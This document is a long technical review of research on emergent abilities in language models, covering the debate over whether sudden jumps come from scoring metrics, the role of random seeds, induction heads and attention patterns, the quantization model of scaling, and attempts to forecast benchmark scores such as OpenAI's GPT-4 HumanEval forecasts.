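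Token edit distance shows what he means by arbitrary. If every digit is one token and the correct answer is 378, then 376 and 978 each have one wrong token and get the same score, though one is off by 2 and the other by 600. If the correct answer is 400, then 399 has three wrong tokens, though it is off by only 1. The measure is useful for tracking how well a model predicts the symbols in an answer, but not for judging how close the answer is to the correct number.

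This reply argues that the jump matters, which is compatible with smooth underlying progress. Wei and colleagues had themselves found such progress in 2022, when they examined LaMDA's loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the score was still close to chance. The mirage paper turned that observation into a general explanation and tested it.

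But Wei denies that every case becomes smooth. One of the six tasks is transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the symbols dictionaries use to show pronunciation. On this task, LaMDA's loss has a large kink, where the loss suddenly starts falling faster. Exact match can't have caused the kink, because loss reflects even small increases in the probability of the correct answer.

The jump may have a more ordinary cause, the amount of training text. According to Wei and colleagues' list of models, the LaMDA models from 1.1 billion to 29 billion parameters all trained on about 130 to 140 billion tokens, while the 69-billion model trained on 292 billion and the largest on 674 billion. Too little text could therefore have slowed progress in the middle of the range, with progress speeding up once the amount increased, which is at about the size where the jump appears. I don't know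 of a test that separates the two explanations, but one could train all the sizes on proportionate amounts of text and see whether the jump remains.

Wei also shows tasks on which scores rise sharply at the same model size under several metrics that give partial credit. Two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare a model's text with a reference answer by looking for shared words and phrases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because metrics that give partial credit can still penalize small errors heavily. As Schaeffer and colleagues explain, BLEU multiplies the scores for matching phrases of one to four words, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word answer can score zero, because it contains no four-word phrase. In simulations, a slight rise in the error rate per token also made ROUGE fall sharply.

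Other critics had argued that the jumps appear because researchers plot compute or model size on a logarithmic axis and test too few sizes. Wei replotted the arithmetic results on a linear axis and still saw a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He accepts that performance would probably look continuous if someone trained a model of every size. But nobody does, and a developer who had seen only the flat part of the curve still couldn't tell where it would rise.

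### Can a smooth score predict the jump?

Wei argues that a smoother metric becomes important once it can be used to predict the metric people care about. Knowing that a model's loss on arithmetic is falling doesn't help much unless it also lets researchers predict when the model will start getting sums right. In 2023, he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could make such predictions.

That objection was reasonable then, but it is much weaker now. Hu and colleagues fitted their curves to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and correctly predicted, to two decimal places, that the 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve 5.99% of HumanEval problems. Their prediction for Emoji Movie was less accurate, at 0.31% compared with an actual 0.26%. Both predictions were for a model only 1.6 times as large as the largest one they used to fit the curves, and it still failed nearly all the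 time.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests small models with hints of different strengths and measures how accuracy depends on both hint strength and model size. A model that scores zero unaided may succeed with a strong hint, so hinted scores provide information that unaided scores don't. The method used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within three percentage points. A curve fitted to the unaided scores alone overestimated it. This is close to what Wei asked for, since the method uses models that seem unable to do the task to forecast a score on the original test.

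Even a smooth score, however, can be hard to predict from compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the mirage paper with the same lead author, tracks individual multiple-choice questions across five model families and twelve benchmarks. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it might have written, rises reliably with compute. On one science test, this probability correlated strongly with compute for about 90% of questions, but for only about 40% when it was measured against just the answer options.

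A multiple-choice score depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as to the correct one. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives each a probability of 1%, with the other 98% spread over answers that are not listed. The correct option then has half of the probability given to the listed options. If a larger model gives the correct option 2% and the wrong one 3%, the correct option's probability has doubled, but its share has fallen to 40%, and the model now chooses the wrong option.

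Switching to the Brier score did not solve this problem, because that score uses the same shares. The mirage paper had reported that performance improves smoothly and predictably under a continuous metric. The follow-up shows that performance on a continuous metric can still be hard to predict.

It is unclear which smooth quantity to use for computer programs and other free-form answers, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out. Researchers can track the probability a model gives to the one correct option in a multiple-choice question, but a programming problem can have thousands of correct solutions. A model may get better at finding one of them without becoming more likely to write the one in the answer key.

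### Smooth progress and new abilities

The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they don't claim large language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They have shown that a jump in exact-match or multiple-choice scores is poor evidence of a sudden change in the model itself. For GPT-3's arithmetic and the LaMDA tasks they rescored, smooth improvement is the better explanation. Wei is right that the sudden rise in the score is real, and that it often matters more to users than the gradual improvement underlying it.

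Models can gain new abilities even when the scoring method makes gradual improvement look sudden. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The gradual increase in height explains the sharp rise, but an athlete who clears the hurdle can still do something that was impossible a month earlier.

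Tasks with many steps have many such hurdles. In the table above, a model that gets each token right half the time completes a ten-token answer once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each token right 97% of the time completes it in 74% of attempts. Even if per-token accuracy improves smoothly between the two models, the first is too unreliable to use for that task.

Chain-of-thought prompting can work in the same way. Suppose a model gets a maths problem right 20% of the time when it answers straight away, and assume for simplicity that this rate stays fixed. Working the problem out takes five steps. If the model gets each step right 70% of the time, it gets all five right only 17% of the time, so writing out the steps lowers its score. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets all five right 59% of the time, and writing them out nearly triples its score. The technique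 can therefore go from harmful to helpful without any sudden change in the model. This could explain why it helped LaMDA only above about 10²³ FLOP, and testing it only on small models would have led to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. For example, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that even the probability a small model assigns to the correct token can jump during training.

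Early publicity claimed much more than the evidence supported. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) said readers need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. Schaeffer said that if it emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." That might be true for a task that someone has already chosen, broken into parts and measured on smaller models. But Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump or when. Windows on Theory adds that for many real tasks, nobody knows the right way to break them into simpler parts until they have been solved, so developers can't track progress on those parts beforehand.

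## Do real thresholds remain under smoother scoring?

Scoring with partial credit turns some sudden gains into gradual ones, but not all. In several experiments, a skill still appears within a short stretch of training, or never appears, even when researchers measure it by loss or by the probability of the correct answer. Most of these experiments use small models and simple skills, so they are better evidence about how networks learn than about how GPT-4 passed the bar exam.

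### A turning point in the loss

Compute is an imperfect measure of a model's progress, because a developer can waste it on a model too large for its training text. Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss instead (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and ran twelve tests on each copy. At the same loss, models of different sizes got about the same scores, so a small model late in training could match a larger one early in training.

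On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar collection of Chinese exam questions), and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gives the correct token an average probability of 11% (geometric mean). This threshold applies only to this experiment, because loss also depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens.

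Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, just as accuracy had. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but that alone doesn't show the hidden progress that the mirage argument predicts. A Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. This version adds up the squared errors on all four options, so lower is better. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, although neither model's answers depend on the question. No model scored below 0.75 until its loss fell to about 2.2.

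The same reasoning weakens one of the results in the mirage paper. Schaeffer and colleagues made the jumps disappear on four LaMDA tasks by switching to the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculate that guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on those tasks, depending on the number of options, and that only the largest LaMDA model did better. If so, much of the smooth curve shows models approaching the score for guessing rather than improving at the task. Du and colleagues inferred from the low values that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options, and their calculation depends on this. The criticism doesn't affect the results on GPT-3's arithmetic.

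Du and colleagues found a turning point rather than a leap, since scores climb gradually once they start to rise. They also marked the two sets of maths problems by exact match and didn't rescore them, so harsh scoring could still explain why those scores stayed flat for so long. On MMLU, having to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions probably doesn't fully explain why scores were flat at first, because a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU is harder because it requires knowledge from school, university and professional courses, while the reading test supplies the passage that contains the answer.

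### The luck of the training run

A number called the random seed determines a training run's random starting parameters and the random order of its examples. Developers usually train one model of each size, so a published scaling curve seldom shows how much of a result was luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times with different seeds.

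Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well, others got almost everything wrong, and few fell in between. As size increased, the share of successful models and their accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

A simplified example shows how this can mislead someone who trains a single model of each size. Suppose that a model either learns a skill and scores 80% or fails to learn it and scores zero, and that its chance of learning the skill rises steadily with size:

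| Relative size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning the skill | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 8% | 20% | 32% | 48% | 60% | 72% |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Developer A, one run per size | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Developer B, one run per size | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

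Developer A would report that the skill emerges between sizes 8 and 16. Developer B would report an odd success at size 2 and a setback at size 4. With these numbers, about 46% of developers would see a single clean jump, at any of five places, and nearly all the others would see at least one setback. The average rises smoothly, but each developer's jump is also real, because each model either has the skill or lacks it.

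Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the hardest token of each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The models still formed two clusters, so exact match did not create the two groups. They found a real threshold too. Highly successful runs first appeared, abruptly, when the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. This minimum was well below the size at which a typical model succeeded, so someone who trained one model of each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

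Luck can make a larger model look worse. In a counting task with 250 random seeds per model size, the average score fell over part of the range as the models got wider, because fewer models succeeded, even though those that did kept improving.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each model's last attention layer and output layer with random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. They repeated this with up to 80 different sets of random values for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. At more than 20%, all of them did about as well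 as guessing or better. The larger model needed a smaller share of MMLU questions, and at 10% none of its copies fell into the group near zero.

A score near zero on a four-option test is much worse than guessing and means that the model did not give usable answers. The split therefore mostly reflects whether a model had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, which is a much more basic skill than knowing law or medicine.

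Even so, the result counts against the view that smoother scoring removes jumps. When Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU questions, the models still formed separate groups, and a statistical test confirmed the split for the smaller model at 10%. Nearly all the models trained with 5% had scored zero on accuracy, but their losses also fell into separate groups. On the training text, however, the losses of all 80 models were spread around a single peak.

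A third experiment tested which grammar rule models learn. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's "does" to the front. A cruder rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Zhao and colleagues trained models on examples that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers. Three-layer models got around 70% right, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models got everything right, but some got everything wrong because they had learned the cruder rule. Extra size made the models consistent, but which rule they followed still depended on chance.

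### Attention patterns and induction heads

Researchers have looked inside the models, mainly at attention, to explain why a skill would appear suddenly. Attention lets a language model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Each of the model's many attention heads gives the earlier tokens different weights, called its attention pattern, and passes on information mainly from the tokens with the most weight.

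The best-studied sudden change is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "leys" came after "Durs" earlier in a story about the Dursleys, the head makes "leys" more likely the next time "Durs" appears. This takes two heads in different layers. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "leys" carries a record of "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, the second head searches for that record, finds "leys", and raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

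Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from more preceding text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, loss was less than 0.15 lower on the 500th token. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic would hardly show. Since the measure is itself a loss, harsh scoring can't explain the rise.

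Two experiments suggest that the heads cause the improvement. Single-layer models normally can't form induction heads, and they never showed the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough, single-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from trained small models also took away much of the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence is only a coarse correlation, based on about 15 saved copies per training run. *What needs to go right for an induction head? (2024)* also found that accuracy on a controlled task rose to 99.99% as the heads formed.

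However, this threshold depends on training time rather than model size. Models with at least two layers passed it at about the same point in training and gained about the same amount, even when their sizes were very different. A model trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, would pass it within the first 2% of its training, so induction heads can't explain why GPT-4 could do things that GPT-3 could not.

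Baherwani and colleagues linked sudden jumps during training to model size. They studied Pythia, a family of open models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one task, the model sees a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and has to supply the missing one. The other tasks were finishing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people the next word should name. In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed tiny for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models. Every model with 160 million parameters or more learned to repeat the digits, but some of the smallest models never did.

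"Sudden" here means within 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the run. The rise could still be gradual within those steps. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked single prompts and found that different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many prompts would look smoother than any individual curve.

Their strongest evidence comes from transplanting attention patterns. They took two consecutive saved copies of a model, the first copy that could do a task and the one just before it, which could not. They then made 16 heads in the earlier copy use the later copy's attention patterns and changed nothing else. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier copy could already process the relevant information but mainly lacked the ability to find it in the text.

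They had chosen those 16 heads because each had a large effect on the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a fixed set of heads is responsible for the skill. The sets of 16 for different examples of the digit task overlapped only partly, though nearly five times as much as random sets would.

An artificial task helps explain why a model might take so long to find the right pattern and then improve so quickly. A model sees a row of 16 cells, each containing 0 or 1, and has to predict a second row. Each new cell depends on whether three particular cells in the first row contain an odd or even number of 1s. Knowing only two of the three doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. A head that has found two of the right cells therefore predicts no better than one that has found none. The arithmetic examples lacked partial credit because of how they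 were scored, but in this task no metric would show partial progress.

When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the model's attention towards the correct cells, the long plateau disappeared and the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. Adding more attention heads also sped up learning. They suspect that each head searches for the pattern separately, so a model with more heads finds it sooner. This would explain why larger models acquire such skills earlier, without assuming that a skill only becomes possible at a certain size.

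Even these jumps can have gradual causes. Windows on Theory describes a network learning a similar odd-or-even task. Its error and loss both fell abruptly, while its weights on the relevant inputs grew steadily. But a researcher could track those weights only if they already knew which inputs mattered.

Not every skill arrives suddenly. In *In-Context Algebra (2025)*, models' ability to copy facts improved in sharp steps, but later abilities, such as ruling out impossible answers, emerged gradually and together. *Convergent Evolution (2026)* reports that models' internal representations of numbers developed smoothly from the start of language training. Among models trained only on three-digit addition, however, one suddenly began to solve new sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while another with a different seed never did better than chance. Training on varied text may make progress more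 gradual than training on one narrow task.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how models can learn some skills suddenly while their overall loss falls smoothly. It assumes that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, called quanta, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. Some skills are often useful and others rarely, and models learn the most useful first.

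Number the skills from the most to the least frequently used, and suppose that each token requires exactly one of them. The model assumes that the fraction of tokens that need skill k follows a power law:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / Z

Here α is a positive number, and Z is the constant that makes the fractions add up to one. Let the loss on a token be H if the model lacks the necessary skill and a lower value, F, if it has it. A model that has learned the first n skills has loss F on the tokens that need those skills and H on the rest, so its average loss is

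L_n = F + (H − F) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + p_{n+3} + …)

The sum in brackets is the fraction of tokens whose skill is still missing. For large n, it is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) / Z from n onwards, which is n^−α / (αZ). Therefore

L_n ≈ F + (H − F) × n^−α / (αZ)

This is a power law with a floor, the same form as the scaling law for GPT-4. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the loss above the floor also falls as a power of model size.

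The steps disappear from view because each one is so small compared with what remains. With α set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Skills learned | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens whose skill is still missing | 5.8% | 0.60% | 0.061% |
| Share of the remaining reducible loss that the next skill removes | 8.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Once a model has learned 1,000 skills, someone watching the total loss could not notice it learning another, even though the change is complete for the tokens that need that skill.

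Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 odd-or-even subtasks, some much more common than others. Performance on each subtask improved abruptly at its own scale, while the average loss followed a power law. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) ran a similar experiment with 64 subtasks in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. The average loss fell over a range about 23 times as wide as the loss on a typical subtask did.

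These tasks show that the explanation can work, but their designers built them out of separate skills. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of real text. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Most tokens may need several skills, or much of what models learn may not come in separate pieces. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything models learn comes in separate pieces, and they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sudden drops could be due to the kind of luck that Zhao and colleagues later measured.

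A more direct test grouped tokens that seemed to rely on the same parts of the smallest model. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but would also be compatible with many others.

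*Physics of Skill Learning (2025)* reports that the theory also usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training, although it predicts well how loss falls as models get larger. One likely reason is that the theory treats skills as independent, when learning one can make another easier to learn. For instance, a network can learn to compute the eighth power of a number much more easily once it can square. Minniti and colleagues therefore rank each skill by how often it is useful divided by how hard it is to learn, given the skills the model already has.

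Dependence between skills would also help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing of a skill varies randomly between seeds, whereas *What do Language Models Learn and When? (2026)* reports that skills emerge in a stable order across models. If a model has to learn squaring before eighth powers, it will learn them in that order in every run, even if the timing varies. In the 16-cell task, where all cells are equally common and none depends on another, the order did change from seed to seed.

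### From simple skills to professional exams

The full GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in which Baherwani and colleagues saw skills appear. Their tasks, such as repeating a string of digits, are also much simpler than choosing between two diagnoses. They say that their findings may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated skills. Du and colleagues did test professional exam questions, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but found a point at which scores start to rise, not a sudden change in what the models had learned. Any claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam because of such a change is therefore an inference from much simpler cases.

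The theory of separate skills gives some reason to doubt that inference. Michaud and colleagues expect a sharp rise on a task that depends on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same time, and a gradual rise on a task whose skills are learned at different scales. The bar exam covers many legal rules, some very common in ordinary text and others very rare. A model should learn them over a wide range of scales, even if it learns each one suddenly.

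Luck should also matter less on a broad exam. Suppose an exam tests 100 unrelated skills, and a smaller model has a 40% chance of learning each one, while a larger model has a 60% chance. A developer who trains one model of each size might see a leap, no change or a setback on any single skill. But on the whole exam, the smaller model would almost always score between 30% and 50%, and the larger one between 50% and 70%.

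A broad exam could still produce a jump if most of its questions depended on one shared skill, such as giving a usable answer or keeping a long argument consistent. The Qwen experiments show this happening with usable answers. To look for a similar jump from consistent argument at GPT-4's scale, researchers would need to train a model of that size many times, and Zhao and colleagues could not afford to do that from scratch even with a half-billion-parameter model.

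## Could the gains have been forecast before training?

Both sudden and gradual gains can be predictable or surprising. A long flat stretch before a jump makes forecasting harder because it leaves no trend to extend. Developers still have good reason to try, since a training run the size of GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings. OpenAI therefore worked hard on methods that behave predictably at every size, then tested how well it could predict the result.

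### OpenAI's two forecasts

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it used no partial results from the GPT-4 run. The final loss was very close to the forecast. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, even the largest of those smaller models had used less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute.

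Predicting code well is not the same as writing working programs, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python problems. This time it used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI found that, over a group of problems,

−mean of log(pass rate) ≈ αC^−k

where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm of a pass rate below one is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. As compute grows, the left side shrinks towards zero, which would mean solving every problem on every attempt.

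OpenAI did not publish its constants, so suppose that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the left side by 30%:

| Compute, as a fraction of GPT-4's | 1/100,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −mean of log(pass rate) | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.45 | 1.72 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| Typical pass rate | 0.7% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 18% | 30% | 43% |

Someone who has tested only the three smallest models can apply the same 30% cut three more times and forecast a typical pass rate of 43% for GPT-4.

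"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which a few hard problems can lower sharply. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time has an ordinary average of 45.5% but a geometric mean of 9.5%. Even a perfect forecast of the geometric mean therefore would not, by itself, predict the headline score.

The formula also breaks down when a model never solves a problem, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI fitted it only to problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts, and it left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and OpenAI reports that most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast for reasons OpenAI does not explain.

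OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts are unusually good evidence because OpenAI recorded them before training finished, whereas most later researchers have "forecast" the scores of models that already existed. But the forecasts left out the 15 problems most likely to show a model gaining an ability it had lacked. OpenAI also published no comparable forecast for the bar exam or the other professional exams whose results it announced at the same time.

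### Scores that fall before they rise

OpenAI admits that some abilities remain hard to predict, and gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a test that asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a woman accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and happens to win. Taking the bet was still a mistake, because on average it would cost her $88. The prompt begins with solved examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model could get all of those right by looking only at the outcome. Accuracy fell as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than they did.

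Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found similar curves in ordinary benchmarks. They ran 56 open models on six multiple-choice tests where scores stay flat and then jump, and sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump did on them. On the hardest questions, scores first fell with compute and then rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell and then kept rising. The two patterns roughly cancelled out at first, which kept the overall score flat. The overall score began to jump at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started rising again.

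Drawing on earlier research, Wu and Lo suggest that performance falls on hard questions because a model may first learn an easier task and apply it where doing so gives the wrong answer. One MMLU question asks which way heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy, but smaller models gave it an average probability of only 18%, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29% to the answer that would be right if the question had said "does". A very weak model spreads its guesses evenly, while a slightly better one recognises the topic but misses the negation. The same explanation would fit Hindsight Neglect, where the easier task is to judge a bet by its outcome, though Wu and Lo did not test it.

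Wu and Lo's account of the easy questions is less convincing. They compare the temporary fall in scores to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. But one of their "easy" questions asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, with the options 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. Small models tended to choose 90%, which is correct, but perhaps only because it was the first option or the largest number. Wu and Lo sorted the questions using the same small models whose scores they then plotted, so some questions may count as easy only because the models shared a bias that happened to match the answer. Scores on those questions would rise as the bias grew stronger, and might dip when it began to fade.

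Wu and Lo also used the split to make forecasts. Using only models below the jump, they fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third. Then they averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this forecast the rise, which an ordinary S-shaped curve missed. But they chose which models counted as below the jump by looking at the full results, which a real forecaster would not have had. The curve for the easy questions was also a fifth-degree polynomial, which can bend in almost any direction beyond the data. The method is better evidence that small models' answers contain early signs of a jump than that anyone could have predicted when it would happen.

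The date would also depend on how developers train their models. Wu and Lo put the MMLU jump at about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute used to train the first GPT-3 model that beat chance on the same test.

### The probability of wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even without such reversals, because they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. Whether it gets the question right depends on how it divides the other 60%:

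| | Correct option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Right |
| Model B | 40% | 45% | 10% | 5% | Wrong |

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't cancel out over a whole benchmark as random noise would, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they did not show that this would work.

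The problem disappears once a model gives the correct option more than half of the probability, since no other option can then be more likely. Multiple-choice scores should therefore become easier to predict as models improve, but this doesn't help anyone forecast the first improvement from a set of weak models.

### Two conclusions from the same models

Two papers with nearly opposite titles draw on the same experiments. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They forecast loss from compute and the amount of training text, and then used the forecast loss, L, to forecast the average error rate on a set of tasks:

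error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from fitting the formula to results from smaller models. If they were 0.8, 2 and 0.7, for example, lowering the loss from 3.5 to 3.0 would cut the error rate from 63% to 56%, and lowering the loss again to 2.5 would cut the error rate to 45%. The second drop in loss is the same size as the first but would reduce the error rate by more.

The loss forecasts were within 0.7% for a model trained with 300 times as much compute as all the runs behind the forecast. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error rate on 17 tasks for models trained with about 20 times as much compute as the runs behind those forecasts. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, those forecasts were off by 0.05% to 3% of the true value.

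Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, they missed the true error rate by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. If the true error rate were 30%, an 82% miss would mean a forecast of about 55% or 5%. An average is easier to forecast because better-than-expected results on some tasks offset worse-than-expected results on others.

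Gadre and colleagues also chose tasks that suited the method. They started with 46 and kept the 17 on which a model with only 154 million parameters beat chance by ten points. Even then, the error of their best prediction grew from 0.05% to 10.6% when they left one fairly large model out of the fit.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks and found that scores closely followed a formula of this kind on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped, scattered widely, showed no trend or got worse as loss improved.

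That 39% often sounds worse than it is, because it measures how often one type of formula fits the scores of fairly small models. Some of the 28 tasks were probably too hard for models of that size. Scores that jump may still follow a regular S-shaped curve, but it is hard to extrapolate from the curve's flat beginning.

I am more worried that the trends are unstable. Lourie and colleagues compared two collections of training text using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. One collection looked better when they measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one research group's models but improved steadily in another's. The two groups used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. A trend found in one laboratory may therefore not hold in another.

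A trained neural network may forecast task scores better than a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains one to extend the curves of task scores, and reports an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law. But the network relies partly on scores from earlier in the same training run, so it is more useful for forecasting the rest of a run than for deciding whether to start one.

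### Making the task easier for small models

If small models all score at chance on a task, a curve fitted to their scores won't predict how larger models will do. Researchers can instead make the task easier, measure how much that raises the scores, and use the result to estimate how larger models will do on the original task.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this by giving small models further training on examples of the task. The models then began to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning earlier in their development, and more examples moved that point earlier still. Snell and colleagues described the shift with the formula

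E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

where D is the number of examples and E is the loss at which scores start to rise. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Using only models with 3 billion parameters, they forecast where scores would start to rise in models with 7 and 13 billion.

The gains on MMLU could be forecast using up to 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model had used. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the figure was up to 3.9 times less, and for a grammar test and CommonsenseQA it was only about two times less.

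A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. In a separate forecast, Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start solving a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. They could not check this because no LLaMA 2 model was that large, but they calculate that a loss difference of 0.15 separates a model of that size from the 70-billion-parameter one. On that curve, a loss difference of 0.1 would correspond to nearly a threefold difference in size, not much less than the fourfold lead they report. Their main forecasts did fall well inside the margin.

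Snell and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting across a fourfold increase in compute falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold. But OpenAI had the much easier task of forecasting progress on problems that its small models could already solve occasionally.

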